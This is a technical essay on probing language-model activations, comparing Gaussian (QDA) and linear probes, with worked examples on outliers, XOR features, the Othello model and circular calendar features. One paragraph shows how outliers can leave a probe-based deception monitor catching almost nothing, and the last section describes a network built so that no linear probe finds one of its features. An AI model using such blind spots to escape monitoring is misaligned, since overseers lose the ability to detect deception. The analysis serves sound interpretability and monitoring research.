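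## What happens when activations are not Gaussian

Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) replaces LDA's shared covariance with a separate matrix for each class, *S*₁ and *S*₀. The log-odds of class 1 become

log-odds = ½(*x* − *m*₀)ᵀ*S*₀⁻¹(*x* − *m*₀) − ½(*x* − *m*₁)ᵀ*S*₁⁻¹(*x* − *m*₁) + ½ log(|*S*₀| / |*S*₁|) + log(π₁/π₀),

where |*S*| is the determinant of the covariance matrix, which grows with the volume that the class occupies. The boundary can now be an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola. But QDA still assumes that each class is Gaussian, and the density of a Gaussian falls off extremely fast. If some activations lie much farther from the mean than a Gaussian allows, QDA can be almost certain of the wrong class.

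### One fit for every subset of neurons

*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) looks for the coordinates of a word's activation, which it calls neurons, that carry grammatical properties such as tense or number. It selects them greedily, first finding the neuron that best predicts tense, then the one that adds most to it, and so on. The paper uses QDA because most other probes would need a separate training run for every candidate set of neurons. With such a probe, choosing 50 of the 768 neurons in one layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, would take 768 runs for the first neuron, 767 for the second, and more than 37,000 in total.

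Any subset of the coordinates of a Gaussian vector is also Gaussian, and its mean and covariance are the matching entries of the full mean and covariance. A single Gaussian fit on all 768 neurons therefore gives a probe for every subset. Logistic regression has to be refit for each subset, because the best weight for one neuron depends on which other neurons the probe uses. LDA also needs only one fit, but its decision boundaries are always linear.

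The paper also defends the Gaussian as the description of the activations that assumes least, since it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. But predictions based on it can still be overconfident.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues probed the last layer of multilingual BERT in 36 languages, along with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. On average, the probes needed only about 35 of BERT's 768 neurons, or about 10 of fastText's dimensions, and adding more helped little. Two BERT neurons largely separated the English present tense from the past.

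They scored their probes mainly by estimated information, which is the label's entropy minus the probe's average loss, where the loss on one prediction is −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. Dividing this estimate by the label's entropy gives normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe no better than guessing from the base rates. Accuracy can hide such a failure. In Latin, the probe was right slightly over 65% of the time, but always choosing the most common value would have done as well, and the NMI was close to zero.

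The paper acknowledges that the activations are unlikely to be Gaussian. The estimated information began to fall once the probe used more than a certain number of neurons, which the paper attributes to neurons that the Gaussian fits badly. For any set of neurons, it therefore reports the highest estimate from any of its subsets. This is a valid lower bound, but it turns a falling curve into a flat one, so the levelling-off near 35 neurons may be partly a limit of the probe. The search also missed two fastText coordinates that encode grammatical number in Portuguese, which were found only with a different, heavier-tailed model.

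### How a bad fit becomes false confidence

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0 for both singular and plural nouns, and QDA fits a variance of 1 to the singular nouns and 4 to the plural ones. If the two classes are equally common, the log-odds of "plural" at activation *x* are 0.375*x*² − 0.69. The probe classifies activations between −1.36 and 1.36 as singular and all others as plural. If both classes really were Gaussian, it would be right 66% of the time.

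Now suppose a singular noun has an activation of 10, which is ten standard deviations from the mean for singular nouns but only five from the mean for plural ones. The log-odds of "plural" are 36.8 nats (units of the natural logarithm), so the probe gives the correct answer a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. The log loss for this noun is 53 bits, although the label contains only 1 bit of information. If one noun in 53 were like this and the probe predicted the other 52 correctly with complete certainty, its accuracy would be 98% but the estimated information would be zero.

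Including such outliers in the training data helps only partly. Adding one noun with a value of 10 to 99 ordinary singular nouns roughly doubles the fitted variance. The Gaussian is then too wide for the ordinary nouns but still too narrow for the outlier, which would have a loss of 18 bits.

Outliers can also ruin a monitor while barely changing its AUROC. Suppose the class with variance 1 consists of honest answers and the class with variance 4 of deceptive ones, and slightly more than 1% of the honest answers have an activation of 10. A threshold that flags only 1% of honest answers must then be at least as high as the outliers' score, which hardly any deceptive answers reach. The monitor would catch almost no deceptive answers, but its AUROC would fall by less than 0.01.

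### Information estimates that fall as neurons are added

In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) measured how badly the Gaussian probe can fail. They tested probes on 29 combinations of language and grammatical property across six languages, again with multilingual BERT, using 100 random subsets of neurons at each of several sizes. They compared the Gaussian probe with a linear probe that was trained once on all 768 neurons and tested with the neurons outside each subset set to zero. Their own latent-variable probe is also linear here, but it trains on randomly drawn subsets so that the same weights work reasonably well for all of them. For this probe, the table gives averages for the better of two versions.

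| Neurons | NMI: Gaussian | NMI: latent-variable | NMI: linear | Accuracy: Gaussian | Accuracy: latent-variable | Accuracy: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.15 | 0.04 | −0.28 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 50 | −1.20 | 0.18 | −0.18 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 100 | −3.97 | 0.31 | −0.06 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 250 | −61.70 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 500 | −413.80 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
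| 768 | −1067.08 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The true information can't behave like the Gaussian column. If *Y* is the label, *X* the neurons already included and *Z* a new one, the chain rule of information theory gives

I(*Y*; *X*, *Z*) = I(*Y*; *X*) + I(*Y*; *Z* | *X*).

The last term is never negative, so adding a neuron can't reduce the true information. The estimate falls short of the true information by the average divergence between the correct probabilities and the probe's. If the estimate falls when a neuron is added, this divergence must have grown, so the fall is due to the probe rather than a loss of information. For six of the 29 combinations, Stańczak and colleagues also retrained a probe for every subset, and the NMI rose steadily from 0.10 at 10 neurons to 0.81 at 768.

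Accuracy and information disagree because accuracy counts a wrong answer the same whether the probe gave the right one a probability of 0.4 or 10⁻¹⁶. For subsets of up to 250 neurons, the Gaussian probe is the most accurate of the three, but a researcher who looked only at NMI would conclude that it is useless. The average of −1067 also overstates the typical failure. The standard deviation across the combinations is 2,420, so a few very bad cases probably account for most of the average.

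Stańczak and colleagues take the fall as confirmation that some neurons aren't Gaussian. They may be right, but too little data would have a similar effect. They kept grammatical values with as few as 20 occurrences, while a covariance matrix over 768 neurons has 295,296 separate entries. Suppose two classes follow the same Gaussian in 500 dimensions, with 1,000 training examples of one and 10,000 of the other. If the classes are equally common, the true log-odds are zero at every point. But the covariance estimated from 1,000 examples is much too narrow in some directions, and QDA without shrinkage would on average favour the larger class by about 170 nats, or over 240 bits. Running the probe on artificial Gaussian data with the study's sample sizes would show how much of the fall comes from estimation error.

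QDA can compute any function a linear probe can, so some setting of its parameters would have matched the linear probe's 0.78 at 768 neurons. QDA did poorly because training fits its parameters to describe the activations rather than to predict the label, and so didn't select that setting.

### Rankings of neurons and the probes that test them

Researchers also use probes to rank neurons by how much they contribute to a property, and often test the ranking with the same probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) separated the two steps in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They ranked neurons by the weights of a linear probe, by the greedy method of the Gaussian probe, and by the difference between class means, which needs no trained probe. They also reversed each ranking and added a random one, for a total of seven. They then trained a linear and a Gaussian probe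 on the top neurons of every ranking, in 156 combinations of nine languages, various grammatical properties and three layers of multilingual BERT.

In almost half of the settings, all the proper rankings beat the random one, which beat all the reversed ones, as expected. The other settings followed two patterns. In one, beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its supposedly best ranking. In the other, the Gaussian probe's accuracy soon stalled or fell, sometimes below that of always guessing the most common value, and the linear probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the Gaussian probe did with its best. In these settings, a higher score reflects how well the probe suits the data, so it can't be used to tell which neurons matter.

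The Gaussian probe's advantage also seems to come partly from memorising words. Beyond a certain number of neurons, its selectivity (accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on random ones) was lower than the linear probe's in every setting. However, it ranked neurons well for small sets, since the linear probe did better with the Gaussian probe's top few neurons than with its own.

The choice of ranking also affects conclusions about whether languages share neurons. When neurons are ranked by the difference between class means, Spanish and French share 70 of their top 100 neurons for grammatical number, compared with 13 expected by chance. The Gaussian ranking rarely showed such consistency across languages. Stańczak and colleagues, however, found significant overlap for number among five languages using their latent-variable probe. A researcher who used only the Gaussian ranking could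 have concluded that BERT encodes number separately in each language.

Antverg and Belinkov also checked which neurons BERT uses. They shifted a word's top-ranked neurons towards their average for the opposite value of a property such as tense, then counted how often the model produced the same word with that property changed, such as "slept" for "sleeps". For English tense in the last layer, the rate reached 51% with 60 neurons from the linear ranking, 46% with 30 from the mean-difference ranking and 41% with 120 from the Gaussian ranking. The Gaussian probe was often the most accurate, but the neurons it selected had less influence on the model's output.

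### How Gaussian the activations of current models are

BERT is small and old by 2026 standards, so these results don't settle how well a Gaussian fits the activations that researchers probe today. Researchers who try to store models with fewer bits have studied the question closely, because extreme values make models harder to compress. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that in every model examined so far, a few coordinates reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical magnitude. These massive activations occur at a single token position and hardly vary between inputs. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them from the more familiar outlier features, which affect whole coordinates.

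A massive activation does little harm to a probe that reads a different token. But if the probe averages over all tokens, a constant value of 8,000 at one position adds 400 to the average of a 20-token text and 40 to that of a 200-token text. That coordinate then mostly reflects text length, and short texts become outliers.

Models differ greatly in how large their activations get. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study that probes for words and their inflections, found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In layers with very large values, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance, while in models without such values it took hundreds of directions to account for that much. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found a milder concentration, with the largest single coordinate accounting for 9% of the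 variance on average and 17% at most. Such concentration is a problem for the mass-mean probe, but it isn't evidence against QDA or LDA, because a Gaussian can have far more variance in some directions than in others.

Tests of whether activations are Gaussian appear to conflict. Singh (2026), in *RDQ*, reports that 27 of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B fail the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of normality, although the paper lists six passing layers rather than five. The test pooled activations from all classes. Two Gaussian classes with different means are not Gaussian when pooled, and one of the failing layers has two peaks. The result is therefore weak evidence against QDA, which assumes only that each class is Gaussian.

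*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing that assumption. It sorts the activations of Llama-3.2-3B by concept, such as the topic of a news article, and examines each neuron within each concept. The average kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, ranged from 3.2 to 4.0 across five datasets, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. For between 91% and nearly 100% of neurons, the cumulative distribution never differed from a Gaussian's by more than 10 percentage points (a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of at most 0.1).

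This is good evidence that most single neurons are roughly Gaussian within a concept, but the distance is not sensitive to rare outliers. If one value in 200 lay ten standard deviations out and the rest were Gaussian, the distance would be only about 0.06. That neuron's kurtosis would be about 23, but an average of 4.0 is consistent with one such neuron in twenty. QDA also assumes that the neurons are jointly Gaussian, which does not follow from each one being Gaussian.

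How closely activations fit a Gaussian also depends on where in the model the probe reads them. *Expected Attention* (2025) describes the inputs to the attention and feed-forward blocks as roughly Gaussian with a few heavy-tailed outliers, and cites earlier work that found a more sharply peaked distribution inside the blocks. In one small model, *Sliding Networks* (2026) measured an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of about 55 inside the first feed-forward block and −0.1 in the activation after that block. These figures describe the distribution of coordinates within one activation, not of one coordinate across inputs, so they are only indirect evidence about QDA. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) explains that departures from a Gaussian can persist because each layer adds its output to the existing activation, which carries earlier departures forward and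 may let them accumulate.

Heavy tails depend partly on a model's architecture and training. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reports an architecture that trained as well as a Llama baseline, with orders of magnitude lower kurtosis in some activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model in which a different optimiser prevented the usual outliers. If a Gaussian probe finds more information in one model than in another, the difference may therefore come from the optimiser rather than from what the models know.

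### Remedies

Shrinkage helps when data is scarce. Qu shrank a single pooled covariance because separate ones break down with only two examples per class. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) shrinks QDA's separate covariances towards multiples of the identity matrix. As with LDA, maximum shrinkage gives the mass-mean probe, if both classes have the same total variance. Shrinkage only partly solves the problem of outliers. In the example of singular and plural nouns, moving both variances halfway to their average of 2.5 lowers the penalty for the outlier from 53 bits to 19. Moving them all the way lowers it to 1 bit, but the probe can then no longer distinguish the two classes.

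Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, doesn't change any of the log-odds from unregularised QDA, because the means and covariances change along with the activations. The same is true of standardising each coordinate separately. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), which standardises activations before training linear probes, notes that most earlier work used raw ones and that standardising doesn't affect whether a linear probe can separate the classes. But if training penalises large weights, standardising does affect which probe it finds. A coordinate that ranges over thousands needs only a tiny weight, so the penalty hardly limits its influence.

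Clipping extreme values limits the effect of outliers. To check that outliers weren't driving its results, *Latent Performance Profiling* capped the five coordinates with the highest variance at three standard deviations. Applying the same rule to the nouns, with the standard deviation computed over both classes together, would move the outlier from 10 to 4.7 and reduce its loss to 11 bits.

A heavy-tailed model is a more thorough solution. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found the Portuguese neurons with a mixture of a Gaussian and a very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. They also note that a fully Bayesian version of their probe would predict with Student's *t*-distribution, whose tails are heavier than a Gaussian's when data are limited. With *t*-distributions of three degrees of freedom and scales of 1 and 2, the loss on the noun at 10 would be about 3 bits, and the loss on any outlier,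 however extreme, could not exceed 3.2. *High-Dimensional Hettmansperger-Randles Estimator and its Applications* (2025) keeps QDA's formula but estimates the means and covariances by a method that resists outliers. The resulting classifier did well in simulations with such *t*-distributions.

A probe can also learn a curved boundary without assuming a distribution for the activations. Zhu and Khalili trained quadratic probes with the logistic loss and a low-rank matrix of quadratic weights. With 4,096 coordinates, the full matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-1 matrix needs only 8,192 numbers. The curvature made little difference in distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, where a linear probe was 92.9% accurate and the quadratic probes were between 88.9% and 94.7% accurate, depending on the rank.

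The easiest remedy is to recalibrate the scores. When a probe is calibrated, about 80% of the examples to which it gives a probability of 80% are positive. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes two standard methods, which it applies to the confidence that models state in words. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant *T*. Platt scaling replaces log-odds *L* with *aL* + *b*, choosing *a* and *b* by logistic regression on held-out labels. With two classes, setting *a* to zero and *b* to the log-odds of the base rate gives an estimated information of zero, so the best choice of *a* and *b* can't give a negative estimate on the data used to fit them.

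A large enough *T* would likewise have removed nearly all the deficit behind the figure of −1067. But temperature scaling doesn't change which label is most probable, so the Gaussian probe's accuracy on all 768 neurons would have stayed at 0.87, compared with 0.95 for the linear probe. Rescaling also preserves the order of the scores, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about other models' activations. AUROC therefore stays the same, and the singular noun at 10 still scores above nearly every plural noun.

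Linear probes can need recalibration too. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that separate correct medical statements from incorrect ones, in 16 combinations of model and language style. The expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, was 0.341. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small sample. Even after Platt scaling, the error in 15 of the 16 combinations was above the conventional limit of 0.05. For one model, the best threshold varied from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the language style, so a threshold chosen on one style could be almost useless on another.

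## What linear probes miss

Linear probes are less sensitive to outliers than QDA, but they detect information only if the classes differ along some direction. What they miss therefore depends on how models encode information.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Many researchers assume the linear representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. They distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak one is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. Lee and colleagues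 therefore want researchers to state the hypothesis for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into the claim that a model stores features linearly and the claim that they can be read back linearly. A model may store features by adding up one direction per feature, even if no linear probe can recover them. If there are many more features than coordinates, the directions overlap, and a linear probe for one feature also picks up interference from others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term "non-linear superposition" for cases where some decoder recovers such a feature but no linear decoder does.

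The main argument for linear probes is that the model's later layers also start with linear maps. Each neuron in a feed-forward block computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, much as a linear probe does, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) suggests that linear representations may emerge because matrix multiplication lets each neuron easily extract its own subset of linear features. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that models regularly renormalise their activations, which may favour storing information in an activation's direction rather than its length. However, it calls the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis "almost certainly false" for language models.

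This argument shows that a network can use linear codes with little computation, but it doesn't rule out the use of other codes. Suppose that *a* and *b* are each +1 or −1. One neuron computes max(0, *a* + *b*) and another computes max(0, −*a* − *b*). Their sum is 2 if *a* and *b* have the same sign and 0 if they don't. Two neurons are therefore enough to extract whether the signs match, which no linear probe could find in the same activation, as the next example shows.

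A linear probe is also less prone to overfitting than a full quadratic one because it has far fewer parameters, and regularisation reduces the risk further. If the weight vector has length at most *B* and every activation has length at most *R*, the expected gap between training and test loss is at most of the order of *BR*/√*n* for *n* training examples, regardless of the number of dimensions. Without regularisation, nothing limits *B*, so the bound is useless.

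*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) defends its use of linear probes by arguing that they impose a minimal inductive bias. Linear probes have few parameters, but they rely on the strong assumption that a feature lies along one direction. The paper's more convincing defence is that its nonlinear probes, though more accurate, gave the same ranking of two models and the same rise and fall in accuracy across layers.

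### The exclusive-or

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, *a* and *b*, each +1 or −1, and that all four combinations are equally common. The label is their product. The positive examples are then (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the negative ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Logicians call this an exclusive-or, or XOR. (Strictly, XOR is true when the two differ, but swapping the names of the classes makes no difference to a probe.)

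Both class means are zero, so the mass-mean direction *m*₁ − *m*₀ is zero. LDA multiplies that difference by *S*⁻¹, so its direction is also zero. Logistic regression's loss is minimized at zero weights, because the loss is convex and its slope there is proportional to the difference between the class means.

A different training objective wouldn't help, because every direction has an AUROC of 0.5. Reversing the signs of both coordinates maps each class to itself, so it leaves the AUROC of every direction unchanged. It also reverses the order of the scores, which turns an AUROC of *A* into 1 − *A*, so *A* must be 0.5. Accuracy can still reach 75%, since the rule "positive if *a* + *b* exceeds 1" gets three of the four combinations right. A linear probe that scores 75% on an XOR is therefore no evidence that the model has a direction for it.

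QDA succeeds because the classes differ in their covariance. Add a little independent Gaussian noise, with variance 0.09, to each coordinate. Within each class, both coordinates then have a variance of 1.09, and their covariance is +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. The two determinants are equal and the means are zero, so QDA's formula reduces to

log-odds = 2*x*₁*x*₂ / (1.09² − 1) ≈ 10.6 *x*₁*x*₂.

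The QDA probe classifies by the sign of *x*₁*x*₂ and gets fewer than one example in 1,000 wrong, although neither class is Gaussian (each consists of two separate clumps). The incorrect Gaussian assumption affects only the probe's confidence. At (1, 1), the true log-odds are about 21.5, and QDA underestimates them. The separation becomes perfect as the noise approaches zero, but with no noise at all the covariance matrices have no inverse, so QDA needs shrinkage. A logistic regression that receives *x*₁*x*₂ as a third coordinate also separates the classes.

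The example shows that a linear probe can fail even when the activation contains the information. The quadratic probe's success doesn't show that the model has computed the product, because the activation contains only *a* and *b* and the probe multiplies them. Any flexible probe may be computing the answer itself in this way. The quadratic probe would succeed on any model that represents both features, including one that never combines them.

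*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) studied a concept in Pythia-410m that depends on the grammatical number of both a subject and its verb. A quadratic probe with nine inputs reached a balanced accuracy of 0.863, while a bilinear probe on the raw activations, with 3,072 inputs, reached 0.730. The comparison favours the quadratic probe because its inputs were the scores of probes already trained on number labels, along with products of those scores. But it shows that a probe can perform well by combining two features that are available separately in the activation.

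### Exclusive-ors that a linear probe can find

A model may also compute the product and give it its own direction. Sam Marks tested this in a LessWrong post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, by putting "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, half of which contained "not", and running them through LLaMA-2-13B. The model had no obvious reason to compute whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present (their XOR), yet a linear probe at layer 14 predicted this almost perfectly. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, linear probes could still tell Alice from Bob, but the probe for the XOR did no better than the 75% accuracy a linear probe can reach without a separate XOR direction.

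The finding may not be general. In the comments, another researcher reported trying to replicate it on a different model, using the name "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the two features. Probes for each feature exceeded 90% accuracy, but the probe for their XOR reached at most 75%. Commenters also noticed that some of Marks's control probes scored well below 50%. Marks had trained on about 2,400 statements, each represented by 5,120 coordinates, and he concluded that splitting such a small dataset had made the training and test sets depend on each other. This explains the scores below chance but does little to explain the nearly perfect ones.

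One commenter hypothesized that a model computes a feature slightly differently depending on which other features are present. If the model represents "Alice" slightly differently in sentences with "not", and the difference is systematic, a probe in thousands of dimensions can use it to recover the XOR of the name and "not", even if the model doesn't use that XOR for anything. Marks's plots fit this explanation, since the XOR appears only in minor directions of variation, while "not" and the name dominate the major ones.

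Such traces can also make a linear probe fail on new data. Suppose the activation has three coordinates, *a*, *b* and κ*ab*, where *a* is the feature of interest and κ is the strength of the product term. If *b* is +1 in all the training data, the third coordinate equals κ*a* and so also predicts *a*. The mass-mean direction is then proportional to (1, 0, κ), and the probe's score, leaving out the constant, is *a*(1 + κ²). When *b* becomes −1, the score falls to *a*(1 − κ²). With κ = 0.5, it shrinks from 1.25*a* to 0.75*a* but keeps the right sign. With κ = 1, it falls to zero. Marks found that a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, which suggests a small κ for names. The probe transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones, a known difficulty for truth probes.

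### The Othello board

The best-known case of a misleading linear result involves a model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations on 20 million random legal games, giving it only the lists of moves and not the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a model trained without all the games that begin with one of the four opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

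Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong on 20.4% to 23.1% of squares, depending on the layer, which was only slightly better than the 26.7% to 28.9% for a network with random weights. The error rate of nonlinear probes with one hidden layer fell from 11.3% after the model's first layer to 1.7% after its seventh. On the random network it stayed above 25%, so these probes can't have computed the board from the move list alone. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represents the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form".

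Nanda and colleagues used the same trained model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was almost perfect. The table gives the error rate at the best layer in each case.

| Labels | Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
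| Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | – | 0.4% |

The colour of a disc is the exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. If we code "mine" as +1 and "yours" as −1, and black to move as +1 and white to move as −1, the product is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. If the model represents these two variables along separate directions, a nonlinear probe can multiply their values to recover the colour, but a linear probe can't.

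Li and colleagues' error rates fit this account closely. Discs covered 47% of the squares in their data, so a probe that always recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong 23.5% of the time. Their linear probes were wrong 20.4% to 23.1% of the time on the model trained on random games, and 23.6% to 24.3% on the one trained on championship games. The probes had apparently learned which squares were occupied and very little about colour. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that occupancy is easy to decode linearly. Their linear probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention layer.

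The model also uses the board that these probes find. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position without the intervention and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues used a more complicated method, adjusting the activation step by step until the nonlinear probe's output matched the altered board, and got 0.12. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) independently found a linear board representation that influences the predicted moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used other methods and also supports the idea that language models learn the board.

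Li and colleagues were right that the model doesn't encode black and white linearly, but it does encode the board linearly when the pieces are labeled "mine" and "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other. A linear probe's failure can therefore depend on the choice of labels as well as the probe family. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Black and white are natural labels for a spectator, but "mine" and "yours" are more useful for predicting the next legal move, since the rules are the same for both players.

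Whether a representation counts as linear can depend on how researchers label the quantity it stores. Gravity, for example, depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If a neuron stored the squared distance, a researcher could correctly call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the more useful quantity. This freedom to relabel weakens the linear representation hypothesis, because almost any nonlinear finding could turn out to be linear under labels that nobody has tried. In the Othello model, the nonlinear probe was useful because it showed that there was a representation to look for. If Li and colleagues had used only linear probes, they might have concluded that the model kept no record of the discs' colours.

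### Days and months on a circle

Some features don't fit on a single line under any natural labels. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They call a feature reducible if it splits into two independent features, as location roughly splits into latitude and longitude, or into features that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Other features are irreducible. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles.

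To test whether models use the circles in which their activations arrange days and months, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, while Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 about days and 143 about months. They then moved the named day's activation to another point on the circle and replaced everything else in that activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a question about the other day. GPT-2 had the circles too, but correctly answered only 8 questions about days and 10 about months, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

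Engels and colleagues found the circle for these experiments with a two-output linear probe trained to predict the cosine and sine of each day's angle. The features are therefore linear in the sense that they lie in a plane, as they note in the paper. A probe with one output can still detect many properties of these features. To detect Monday, for example, it can use the direction that points at Monday, along which Monday scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. But no direction in the plane explains more than 66% of the variance in the number of the day from 1 to 7, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle and six apart in number.

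If a model places the twelve months evenly around a perfect circle, a linear probe restricted to the plane of that circle fails completely at separating odd months from even ones. The two groups form hexagons with the same centre, so every direction in the plane has an AUROC of 0.5. The hexagons also have the same covariance, so QDA fails as well. The simplest polynomial that separates them has degree six. In a real model, a linear probe would probably still succeed, because the month names also differ in many directions outside the plane. A probe with thousands of coordinates can use those differences to memorise which months are odd without finding any structure on the circle.

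*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the points between two days on the weekday circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday and "very late" towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous representation of time. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, clock times shift the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and "very rainy" shifts it about as much as clock times do. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle, and that time of day has its own direction.

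In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating halfway around a circle of months. The model does the addition at layer 18, on the last token of the question. A probe for the circle of months doesn't reliably detect a circle at that token until layers 22 to 25, but linear probes for the sine and cosine of the *sum*, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, detect circles at layer 18. Changing the activation along the directions these probes learned also changes the answer, even though the probes were trained on ordinary additions.

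This is consistent with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, who changed the activation of the day named in the question, because the model can represent that day on a circle and still do the addition in another form. As with Othello, the conclusion about layer 18 depends on the probe's labels. Someone who probed only for a circle with a period of 12 would have concluded that the model had not yet worked out the answer.

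Probes can also fit curves more general than circles. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) does this by learning a linear map from the activation to the subspace that contains the curve. However, curved representations still limit what a linear probe can find.

### A feature built to defeat logistic regression

In the Othello model and the calendar circles, a linear probe with suitable labels eventually found the feature. In 2026, BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, set a puzzle in which relabelling does not help. The puzzle uses a small network that detects eight independent properties of a short text, such as whether it mentions food, a country or a person. The network gets each property right more than 95% of the time, but logistic regression cannot detect one of them in a hidden layer with 64 coordinates.

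A solver who posted on LessWrong trained a linear and a nonlinear probe for each property. For seven properties, both probes had AUROCs of at least 0.995. For "mentions a country", the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.487 and the nonlinear probe 0.987. A quadratic probe on the eight main directions of variation reached 0.973, and nearly all of its success came from a single direction, which had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the direction for food.

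The network stores whether a text mentions food and whether it mentions a country on the same axis. In a simplified version, a text scores +3 if it mentions only food, +1 if it mentions both, −1 if it mentions only a country, and −3 if it mentions neither. The sign shows whether the text mentions food, and a score near zero shows that it mentions a country. Because the texts without a country lie at both ends of the axis, the AUROC of the raw score for "country" is 0.5. Squaring the scores separates the classes, giving 1 for texts with a country and 9 for the rest. In the actual network, the square of the projection on the food direction predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976. The solver also checked whether "country" was a simple logical combination of any two other properties, and it wasn't.

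Somebody designed this network to hide a feature, so it isn't evidence of how often language models do the same on their own. But it does prove that a network can classify a property accurately while every linear probe for that property at one layer performs at chance. This is worrying for anyone who uses probes to look for hidden capabilities, because a linear probe would give the same result if the property were absent. Lee and colleagues list a related example that arose without such design. In a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, researchers found that a token's position was encoded in concentric layers, like an onion's, rather than along a direction.

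### Nonlinear probes on large models

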